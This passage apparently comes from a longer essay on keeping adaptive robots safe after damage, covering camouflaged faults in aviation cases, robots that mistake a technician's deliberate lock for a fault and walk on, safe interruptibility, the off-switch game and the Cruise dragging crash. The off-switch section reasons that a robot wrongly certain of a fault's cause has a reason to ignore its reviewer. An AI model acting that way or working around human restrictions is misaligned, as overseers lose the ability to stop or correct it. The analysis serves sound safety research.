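Zhou and colleagues argue that safety evidence remains usable only while the assumptions behind it hold. They list what engineers should check after different kinds of change, and most of the list applies to a damaged robot.

| What has changed | Evidence from before | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Violations counted in tests | Violations in old and new conditions, including during the adaptation |
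| The body's dynamics or its connections to the software | A safe region calculated from a model | Sensors, actuator limits, control timing and the state in which a backup takes over |
| The monitor or the backup controller | False-alarm rates and estimates of recovery | Missed hazards, response delays and whether recovery is still possible |
| The surroundings | Safety limits established in a laboratory | Whether the tests cover the new conditions and the commands still have the same effect |

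A lost leg can affect the first three rows of the table at once. The robot adopts a new gait, its actuators have new limits, and its monitor receives data unlike any it has processed. Zhou and colleagues recommend assessing the policy, monitor and backup controller together, because they may fail in combination even if each passes its own test. For example, a monitor that raises the alarm 0.5 seconds before a fall is adequate if the backup controller needs 0.3 seconds to prevent it, but not if a weakened leg increases that time to 0.8 seconds.

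As Zhou and colleagues put it, restoring an old policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault. Rollback works well when a software update caused the problem, but after damage it gives the robot a policy that engineers approved for a body it no longer has. An operator who sees "last approved version restored" on a screen could easily find it more reassuring than they should.

Nguyen and colleagues find that current safeguards for humanoids largely overlook changes to the body. Earlier research on software agents that modify themselves identified four sources of growing risk: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. Nguyen and colleagues add drift in the body as a fifth, which they consider especially serious because every other safeguard depends on the body model.

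They also propose that no update should be allowed to worsen a protected set of safety measures, and they know of no humanoid system that enforces this. A humanoid with a weak ankle probably can't stop as quickly as before, whatever its policy, so a rule that compared it with its performance before the damage would reject every update, including the ones that made it safer. Comparing each update with the best the damaged body can do would be more sensible, but that again requires an accurate model of the damaged body.

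They also suggest linking the size of an update to the robot's uncertainty. A humanoid with a replacement gripper would at first make only small corrections to its grasp, test them, and make larger ones as its predictions improved. This suits a planned replacement, because the robot can be told about the new part, but after an unnoticed fault it may be quite certain of wrong predictions.

### Can the robot recompute its own safe region?

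One could object that this is only an engineering problem, because a robot that can learn how its damaged body moves can use that knowledge to recalculate its safe region, probably faster and more accurately than a person could. Some experimental work supports this objection. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) trained a neural network to store the safe regions for a range of conditions, so that a vehicle can look up the right one immediately.

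The method was tested in a simulated chase between two vehicles, both moving at 0.75 m/s. An engine failure halved the pursued vehicle's maximum turning rate, from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. With the old safe region, the vehicle's software wrongly classed its position as safe, so it kept heading for its goal and collided with the pursuer. With the updated region, the software detected the danger at once and steered away as hard as it could.

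But the second vehicle was already outside its safe region when the software detected the danger. It escaped narrowly, and only after the fault had cleared and it could turn at full speed again. A robot that has lost a leg can't rely on the fault clearing. In the braking example, suppose the brakes fail when the wall is 0.8 m away and the robot instantly updates its limit. It brakes at once but still hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. This is better than hitting it at 1.4 m/s, but the robot is still 0.2 m short of the distance it needs to stop. It could have avoided the collision only by moving more slowly or keeping farther from the wall before the fault.

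The robot also has to measure its new limits, which ordinary movement may not reveal. If it usually brakes at 1 m/s², its recent data fit a maximum deceleration of 2 m/s² as well as one of 4 m/s². To find out which is right, it has to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a damaged machine.

Even good data may not help if nobody expected that kind of fault. Borquez and colleagues had to decide in advance which quantities could change. Their method gives no formal guarantee, and they leave hardware tests and uncertainty about those quantities to future work. Zhou and colleagues discuss a 2019 method by Fulton and Platzer that keeps several models of the machine and discards those that the machine's behaviour contradicts. The proof of safety holds only if one of the models is accurate. A robot whose models covered only weak brakes and a slippery floor could settle on one of these when the real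 cause was a loose wheel.

Zhou and colleagues point out that when the same learned model both plans movements and checks them, an error in its predictions can affect both. If the model overestimates how well the robot can brake, the planner sets too high a speed and the safety filter approves it. An independent measurement, such as the stopping distance recorded by a camera on the wall, could catch the error.

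The objection still holds in many cases. If the robot is standing still, the fault is of a foreseen kind and a careful test has measured what it can still do, the recalculated safe region is likely to be better than an operator's guess. Nobody can judge by eye how far a damaged hexapod can lean before it falls, so requiring a person to approve the region would add little. The operator is more useful for judging whether the test matched the conditions the robot will face. A brake test on dry concrete doesn't show how far the robot will slide on the wet ramp by the loading door, and the operator may know that the ramp is on its route.

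## Hidden damage and misread restrictions

An operator can contribute that kind of local knowledge only if they know something has changed, and successful compensation removes the usual signs, such as a limp. A robot that has adapted well enough to keep its normal speed may finish its round on a failing motor without anyone noticing. Compensation causes a different problem when a person has restricted the robot on purpose. If the robot adapts whenever its performance drops, it may treat the restriction as a fault and learn to work despite it.

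### How a controller camouflages a failure

Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* how automation hides faults in factories and aircraft. A sudden breakdown is fairly easy to notice, but a controller can "camouflage" a gradual failure by counteracting every change in the quantity it controls. No trend is visible until the controller can no longer compensate.

Take a robot's knee motor. Suppose normal walking needs 40% of the motor's full torque, and the motor slowly weakens to a fraction k of its original strength. To keep the joint moving as before, the controller has to raise its command, as a share of the maximum, to

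u = 0.4 / k

The command is 50% when the motor has 80% of its strength left, 80% at half strength, and 100% at 40% strength. The robot walks at its normal speed throughout, and the joint falls behind only when the motor weakens further. A search triggered by a drop in speed would therefore not start until the motor had lost more than 60% of its strength, and by then the knee would have no torque to spare for a slope or a push.

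Bainbridge recommended that the automation also watch for unusual movements in the variables it controls. She argued further that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Human operators' performance declines gradually under strain, which people often count as a strength, but she did not want engineers to copy this in computers because it makes failures harder to detect. Researchers working on damage recovery aim for nearly the opposite, since they usually rate a recovery higher when the robot loses less speed. Few owners would give up that speed in a flooded tunnel or a reactor building. Her objection is easier to meet if the robot makes its compensation visible.

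### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles was flying at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened next.

The outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three, and about a minute and a half later it went out. With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the panels on the wings that make an aircraft roll. It kept turning the control wheel to the left until it reached its limit of 22.9 degrees.

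| Time | Control wheel | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 31% | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 100% | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | 100% | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 96% | 23° right |

Until the autopilot reached the limit of its movement, the aircraft barely banked, and its heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. The falling airspeed and the position of the control wheel were the only signs in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse. The captain's hands were not on the wheel, and he did not normally check its position.

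He was concentrating on the airspeed. At 10:14:50, with the aircraft banked 64 degrees to the right, he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within about four seconds the wheel returned to centre, removing the autopilot's correction. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. The dive had torn off parts of the tail and seriously injured two people.

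The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The accident was still avoidable. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews had dealt with it. The procedure in the captain's training manual was to apply rudder after an engine failure and disconnect the autopilot, and he had more than three minutes to do so.

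This autopilot was not adaptive, and the fault was a loss of thrust rather than a broken part. But a robot whose other legs make up for a weak one would hide the problem in much the same way, and taking over would be similarly dangerous. If an operator switches an adapted robot to remote control, and the manual mode uses the standard six-legged gait, the robot stops compensating just when the operator knows least about the fault.

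### What the X-15's controller did

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. It compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the rate the pilot had commanded, and multiplied the difference by a number called the gain to set how far the control surfaces moved. These surfaces have a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the edge of space, so no single gain suits a whole flight. The MH-96 raised the gain until the system was about to oscillate and then lowered it.

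The X-15's adaptive control system hid many problems on ordinary flights. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), which covers 65 flights, pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in the air. Engineers once fitted a distorted tail panel that had made another aircraft roll to one side. Another time, they coated one tail panel so thickly that its cross-section was an inch deeper than the other's. Neither change affected the handling. The system also corrected for a misaligned engine, within the limits of how far it could move the control surfaces. Pilots generally liked this but missed having some familiar cues. In other aircraft, for example, the nose rises or drops when the landing gear comes down, which confirms that the gear has moved.

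On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft to more than 260,000 feet and was killed on the way down. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe what happened in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing from an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on. Adams rocked the wings further than planned, and the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. He reported the lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, but the flight controller kept telling him he was in good shape.

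Adams then took manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. His main attitude display was in a mode that pilots seldom used, and his responses suggest that he read it as if it were in the usual one. The aircraft went into a spin, came out after three turns and entered an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

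The adaptive controller was largely responsible for how this chain of events ended, though not for starting it. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. They also think the ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when they saw signs of malfunction.

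According to NASA, the system was prone to this kind of failure because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. If pitch used all their available movement, none remained for roll. NASA also reports that the part of the system that set the gain had gone wrong on two earlier flights. It was designed to lower the gain when it detected fast oscillations, but large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and hidden the oscillations. It therefore raised the gain further, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In that case, the problem was hidden from the controller's own monitoring as well as from the pilot.

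In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the crash using models of the aircraft and its MH-96 controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the controller began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

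The 80% loss of a tail surface's effect was an assumption that nobody confirmed, so the simulation shows only that such a fault could have led to a similar crash. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same three engineers say they aimed to find out how the aircraft and controller "might have led" to the instability.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre despite the same simulated fault. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That is a lot to infer from one kind of simulated failure. Their controller remains stable when a surface reaches the end of its travel because engineers have programmed that limit into it. A surface that jams halfway has a new limit, so the controller would have the same problem as a safety filter still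 based on the original brakes.

The crash is also weak evidence that compensation hides faults, because the signs were visible that day and people on the ground failed to act on them. The ordinary X-15 flights are good evidence of it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. A single accident can show how such a system may fail, but it is little evidence of how often that will happen.

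### Pilots and simulated failures

Tests in which engineers choose the fault show more clearly what pilots notice. In the X-15 simulator, NASA engineers changed the aerodynamics until the aircraft was uncontrollable without assistance. Pilots still rated the handling as acceptable when the MH-96 was working near its ideal gain. The handling therefore gave them little indication that they could no longer fly the aircraft unassisted.

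*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes later NASA flight tests of a modified F-15 in which software froze one of the movable tail surfaces to imitate a mechanical failure. When a neural network adapted the controls, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but pilots tended to get into roll oscillations in which their corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other. A pilot also adapts to a damaged aircraft, so two adjustments were going on at once, and neither the pilot nor the network had direct information about what the other was doing.

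Trujillo and Gregory (2013) report in *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting* that pilots flew more accurately and with less effort when the controller adapted, and that an adaptation time of three seconds helped most. Some pilots also had a display showing how much of the aircraft's remaining safe range a manoeuvre was using. With the display, they held their altitude less accurately and found the task more mentally demanding. Trujillo and Gregory thought that better awareness of the aircraft's condition might outweigh these drawbacks. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about simply giving a busy person another gauge to watch.

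### Reporting the effort

A measure of effort could have been useful on Flight 006. An alert set at 80% of the autopilot's limit would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft was still almost level at 10:13:10, and he could have corrected the imbalance with the rudder.

A fixed threshold works less well for a walking robot. Suppose the knee needs 40% of its full torque on level ground and 60% on a ramp. If the motor loses a fifth of its strength, the commands rise to 50% and 75%. An alert set at 70% would then go off on every ramp but never on level ground. The better measure is the actual command divided by the command a healthy robot would need for the same movement. This ratio is 1.25 on both surfaces, because it depends only on the condition of the motor. Calculating it requires the slope, the payload and an accurate model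 of the healthy robot, so the reality gap would cause some false alarms.

A single number can also miss a serious fault. If a hexapod loses a leg and spreads its weight evenly over the other five, each carries only 20% more, which might not trigger an alert on any one motor. A report should also cover changes that affect several joints at once, such as a difference between the left and right sides or a rise in total energy use. Some damage needs no compensation, so no measure of effort would reveal it. For example, a cracked leg may carry its normal load until it snaps.

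Such a measure is easier to obtain in some designs than in others. The controller of Deng and colleagues' robotic hand already calculates the size of each correction it adds. LocoFormer has no separate correction to measure, so engineers would have to compare its commands with records from undamaged robots.

Somebody also has to act on the report. The X-15's flight controllers had erratic data and a warning from a worried colleague, and they still told the pilot that all was well. A robot could make its condition harder to overlook by moving more slowly once its effort passes a limit, even if it could keep up its normal speed. People nearby would notice the slower movement without looking at a screen, and a slow robot also does less harm if its compensation suddenly fails. Slowing down would be close to the obvious failure that Bainbridge wanted, but the robot would lose some of the performance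 that adaptation had recovered.

### A leg locked on purpose

Suppose a technician wants to inspect a cable in the lower leg of a six-legged robot. She pushes a steel pin through the left front knee so that it can't bend, and leaves the power on because she needs to read the motor current. The robot then receives a command to continue its round. Its speed falls below the threshold, so it starts to try other gaits. A minute later it is walking away on five legs, dragging her test lead. It has treated the pin as a knee failure and logged a successful recovery.

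The robot has done what its engineers designed it to do when a joint stops moving. It has not resisted the technician, and it is not trying to avoid maintenance. The Go2 did much the same when Liu and colleagues locked its knee in software. They wanted it to keep walking, but the policy's observations would have been the same if they had locked the knee to keep the robot still.

Zhou and colleagues point out that failures are hard to diagnose because a robot observes only partial and noisy traces of what has happened. Even perfect measurements would not be enough to distinguish a seized knee from a pinned one, since both can produce the same joint angle and motor current. The difference lies in what the technician intended, which the robot can learn only from her, from a maintenance record or from circumstances such as being in the service bay.

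If the robot stores the new gait or updates its body model, it may keep sparing the left front leg after the technician has removed the pin. A ten-minute inspection could then leave the other five legs carrying extra load for weeks. Other restrictions can be misread in the same way. For example, a system that measures only speed would treat a temporary speed limit near a school group as a loss of performance.

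### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied the related problem of how to stop a learning system from treating human interruptions as part of its task. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

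Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the robot moves its estimate towards a target. Two common methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, use different targets:

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, ·)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount for later rewards. Sarsa uses a′, the action the robot takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whether or not the robot takes it.

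Suppose a robot earns 6 for sorting boxes inside and 10 for fetching them from outside. When it goes outside, a person makes it stand still half the time, which earns it nothing. If later rewards are not discounted, the value of going out under Sarsa is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot comes to prefer staying in. Under Q-learning, the value is 10 because fetching is still the best action outside even on days when a person prevents it, so the interruptions do not affect the robot's preference.

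Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from eventually converging on the behaviour that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but a small change makes it safely interruptible. The modified version updates its value estimates using a next action, a′, drawn from the robot's own policy as if nobody had interrupted, instead of the action the person imposed.

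The proofs describe behavior after unlimited learning in a world with a finite number of states. The learner also has to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't be guaranteed to work from the start, though their chance of working can approach 100% over time. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a heavy robot.

The pinned knee poses a more basic problem because it doesn't fit Orseau and Armstrong's assumption that an interruption replaces the robot's action with another one. The pin instead changes what the robot's command does. When the robot commands a normal step, the leg fails to bend, and the robot records that normal steps no longer work. Q-learning and a search through a repertoire would both treat this as a fact about the world. To protect the robot's learning, engineers would have to mark the data recorded during the restriction and exclude them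 from any retained change.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes a learned bias, but it gives the robot no positive reason to accept a person's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when a robot would have such a reason. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. It is uncertain about U, the value of the action to the person. Acting has an expected value of E[U], and switching off is worth zero. If the person knows U and chooses correctly, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is then never worse than acting or switching off, because the person permits the good actions and prevents the harmful ones.

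Suppose the robot with the locked knee estimates a 70% chance that walking on is worth 10 to its owner, and a 30% chance that it is worth −20 because someone has their hands in the leg. Walking on has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person would stop the robot in the bad case.

The result assumes that the person knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly, that waiting has no downside, and that the robot estimates its own uncertainty realistically. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the lock is an ordinary fault, and the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4, so a robot that maximises expected value would keep walking rather than wait. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a robot that is wrongly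 certain about the cause of a fault has a reason to ignore the reviewer.

The robot must also aim to benefit its owner while being uncertain what would do so. The hexapod's search defines a faster gait as better, so a person's opinion could add nothing. Even a robot designed like the one in the off-switch game would need to recognise the pin as a message from a person. If it classified the pin as a broken knee, it would learn nothing about what the technician wanted.

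### Is a hardware stop enough?

A practical engineer might reply that none of this theory is necessary. The technician should cut power to the motors with a switch that works independently of the software, and lock the switch off before she touches the leg. US workplace rules already require this for most servicing of industrial machinery. A robot without motor power can't walk away, regardless of its software's diagnosis of the knee.

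This reply is largely right about the technician's safety. An independent stop doesn't depend on the robot's reward, its probabilities or its interpretation of the pin, so the robot should have one even if its software is well designed. But the stop shuts down the whole machine, and many restrictions are partial. A technician may need five legs powered while she tests the sixth, and a site manager who lowers the speed limit wants the robot to keep working. Cutting the power may also be dangerous if the robot has to balance.

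Stopping the robot also doesn't reset it. When the power returns, the pin may still be in place, or the software may already have stored a gait that avoids the leg. Someone also has to decide to press the button. The captain of Flight 006 could have disconnected the autopilot at any time, but nothing he was looking at gave him a reason to do so early enough.

The stop therefore needs to be combined with a way to label restrictions. A technician who pins a knee could turn a key that marks the joint as deliberately out of service. The software would then not search, or would search only within limits she had set, and would keep the resulting data out of its body model. People forget to turn keys, so if a joint locked while the robot was switched off or in the service bay, the software should also ask whether somebody locked it before adapting. This question is well suited to a person because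 whoever locked the joint can answer in seconds and with certainty.

### Failing the task

Software agents can also confuse faults with restrictions. If an agent can't open a folder, the server may be broken or an administrator may have withdrawn the agent's access. An agent that treats every obstacle as a technical problem may try to complete the task in a way the administrator meant to prevent.

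Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own AI models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow these requirements. It intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

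The rule covers what a model should do once it knows it faces a restriction, but it does not help the model recognise one. Recognition is somewhat easier in software, because an administrator can attach an explanation to a refused request, while a steel pin has none unless someone labels it. If the robot knew the technician had pinned its knee, the equivalent rule would require it to stay where it was and report the inspection round as unfinished. An engineer who scored it only on completed rounds would count that as a failure.

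## When stopping is more dangerous than continuing

Whether pausing is the cautious choice, as people tend to assume, depends on what happens to the machine when it stops. A six-legged robot with a pinned knee in a service bay can stand on its other legs and lose only time, but a humanoid whose knee seizes halfway through a step may fall over if it stops.

A robot can stop by cutting the power to its motors, which leaves its joints limp unless brakes hold them, or by using motors or brakes to hold every joint in place. Instead of stopping at once, it can first move to a safer place or posture, such as the side of a corridor or a crouch, or it can carry on with its mission. For a wheeled cart on a level floor, cutting the power and holding position have much the same effect. For an arm tipping acid from one vessel into another, neither is safe. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*,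 therefore recommends that engineers define approved ways for a robot to end each action, and test them by withdrawing, at random moments, its permission to act.

### Freezing in mid-stride

A stationary robot can hold a pose only if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A walking humanoid's centre of mass is often outside that area, and the robot stays up by putting its next foot in the right place. The engineering association IEEE (2025) warns in a report on humanoid standards that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable. Cutting the power and locking the joints is a conventional way to make a bolted-down industrial arm safe, but a humanoid stopped this way may topple.

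It also topples quickly. Suppose a humanoid's joints lock in mid-stride, and treat it as a point mass on a rigid rod that pivots at the front foot. The horizontal distance of the mass past the pivot after t seconds is roughly

x(t) = x₀ cosh(t/τ) + vτ sinh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

Here x₀ is the distance at the moment the joints lock, v is the forward speed, h is the height of the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cosh and sinh grow almost exponentially. With a height of 0.9 m, τ is 0.3 seconds. If the mass starts 5 cm past the pivot and moves at 0.5 m/s, it is half a metre past the pivot after half a second, and the robot is leaning by about 30 degrees.

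China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, recommend a maximum speed of half a metre per second near people, according to the newspaper 北京日报 (*Beijing Daily*, 2026). Such a limit makes a collision gentler, but it doesn't make it safe to freeze the robot in mid-stride, and no operator could respond in half a second.

Damage can also make freezing unsafe for a robot that could previously freeze safely at any time. In a tripod gait, a hexapod always has at least three feet on the ground. If it loses its middle left leg, one of its two tripods is reduced to the front and rear right feet. A stop command while the robot is standing on those two feet tips it onto its left side, while the same command half a cycle later leaves it standing. Testing the stop button on the intact robot would not have revealed this.

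As an example for future standards, IEEE outlines five levels of response to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0, the robot cuts all power. At level 1, it brakes its joints, and at level 2, it curls up, whatever is around it. At level 3, it observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can, and some versions keep enough power in the joints to do so after the main supply fails. At level 4, the robot always moves so that a sudden loss of power would endanger nobody, for instance by keeping a posture from which it would collapse away from people. After damage, a robot may no longer have the legs it needs for level 3. Level 4 requires an accurate prediction of which way the robot would fall, and a missing leg can change the direction.

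Existing safety standards offer little help. Most require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a humanoid may have to take another step or throw out an arm to avoid falling, and either could hit someone. IEEE also finds no standard test of how reliably a robot can recover its balance. Standards for other machinery rate safety functions by dangerous failures per hour. That measure suits a relay that wears out better than a balance controller, which may work on concrete but fail on a loose mat even though no part has broken.

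When ISO proposed a new standard, it acknowledged that its existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover industrial machines that balance actively. The new standard, now a committee draft, excludes underwater and airborne robots, hazards specific to nuclear sites, and any place open to the public. It therefore largely leaves out flooded tunnels and reactor buildings, where the case for adaptation is strongest.

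### A drone that has lost a rotor

A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, has no position to freeze in. If one rotor fails at a height of 20 metres and the drone simply drops, it hits the ground after

√(2 × 20 / 9.8) ≈ 2 seconds

The eight-second trials of Cully and colleagues' hexapod would be out of the question.

Two of a quadcopter's rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel out. When one fails, the other three can't both keep the drone level and stop it from turning. *Stability and Control of a Quadrocopter Despite the Complete Loss of One, Two, or Three Propellers* (Mueller and D'Andrea, 2014) describes a controller that gives up control of the heading. The drone spins continuously, and the controller steers it by tilting the axis of the spin. The drone can still hover, travel and land.

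Early demonstrations relied on external systems to track the drone's position, but Sun, Cioffi and colleagues (2021) used only onboard sensors in *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight Despite Rotor Failure With Onboard Vision Sensors*. Their damaged drone turned more than three times a second, which blurred ordinary camera images. An event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, worked better, especially in dim light.

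Spinning flight is a good way to reach the ground but a poor way to finish a delivery. In the simplest arrangement, the controller also turns off the rotor opposite the failed one, so two rotors carry the weight that four carried before. Each has to produce twice its normal thrust. The power a rotor needs in a hover rises roughly with thrust to the power of 1.5, so the total changes by a factor of

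(2 × 2¹·⁵) / 4 ≈ 1.4

The battery then lasts about 30% less time, and the two working motors run much harder than usual. A drone whose motors can't double their thrust would sink.

No person could approve the switch to spinning flight in two seconds, but engineers can test and approve the controller before takeoff because the loss of a rotor is easy to foresee. Once the drone is stable, its time to danger grows from seconds to the minutes left in its battery. An operator who can see a crowd below and an empty car park beyond it then has time to choose where the drone should land.

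### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with its California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged the timelines from the two reports.

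The taxi was empty and no remote supervisor was watching it continuously. It was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light changed, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The taxi had been tracking her for about 30 seconds. Its software predicted she would be out of its lane in time, so it kept accelerating as she crossed. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph and threw her in front of the taxi.

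| Time relative to the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman, and the taxi soon begins to lose track of her |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 s | The taxi sends its first commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
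| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the taxi is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Differences between the wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her by triggering its brakes the moment she landed in its lane, but concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It judged the second movement differently, because an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

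The second movement resulted partly from an error about where the impact had occurred. The software located collisions using the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software responded to this side impact by trying to pull over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and moved the taxi forward.

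Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented this, because after a collision the software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. It was wrong about where she was. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. A check for mismatched wheel speeds eventually stopped the taxi. Without it, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

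Engineers had programmed the pull-over in advance as the response to certain collisions, so it was not learned adaptation, although the taxi did use machine learning to predict how people would move. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash. The collision is therefore evidence about contingency plans, which are approved on the condition that the system diagnoses the accident correctly. The taxi misdiagnosed this one and carried out a plan approved for a different kind of accident.

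An adaptive robot could make a worse mistake in the same situation. A person trapped under a machine slows it down, and a loss of speed starts the hexapod's search for a new gait. A search that rewarded only speed would favour whichever movement best overcame the resistance from the person's body.

Pulling over is often sensible, since a stationary car can block traffic or a fire engine. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design. The industry calls the resulting stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but he objects that a stable stop does not necessarily carry the least risk. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi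 had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. The staff would have needed more time after connecting to understand the scene. The harm such waits can cause is a separate question, but this taxi would have been waiting in the lane it was trying to reach.

Cruise could hardly have learned of the flaw from experience beforehand. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the US road safety regulator's investigation, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians. Only five were collisions, so the company had very little real-world evidence about what its cars did after hitting someone.

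The people who knew about the dragging did not pass the information on effectively. Remote contractors in Arizona saw the taxi pulling over, but the company's crisis team did not establish that it had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours later. The first videos the taxi sent ended before it moved the second time. Cruise executives failed to explain the dragging in their first meetings with several regulators, and California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that, with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary. The company had ceased operations by January 2025.

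### Waiting for Earth

Spacecraft can usually pause safely after a fault, and engineers have long relied on this. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it typically enters safe mode. It turns off its scientific instruments, points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps a radio link open and waits for instructions. It must still actively control its orientation, or it might lose power or contact with Earth. But it can often stay in safe mode for days, and nobody is nearby to get hurt.

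A rover on Mars can wait even more easily, because it is standing on the ground. The right front wheel of NASA's Spirit jammed in 2006, and its drivers on Earth worked out how to drive it backwards, dragging the dead wheel. Engineers first noticed serious damage to the wheels of another rover, Curiosity, in 2013. They chose smoother routes, and in 2017 they sent it software that adjusts each wheel's speed to reduce its load. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which is negligible compared with the days or months these decisions took. The rovers could wait that long, so there was little reason to let them find a new way of driving by themselves.

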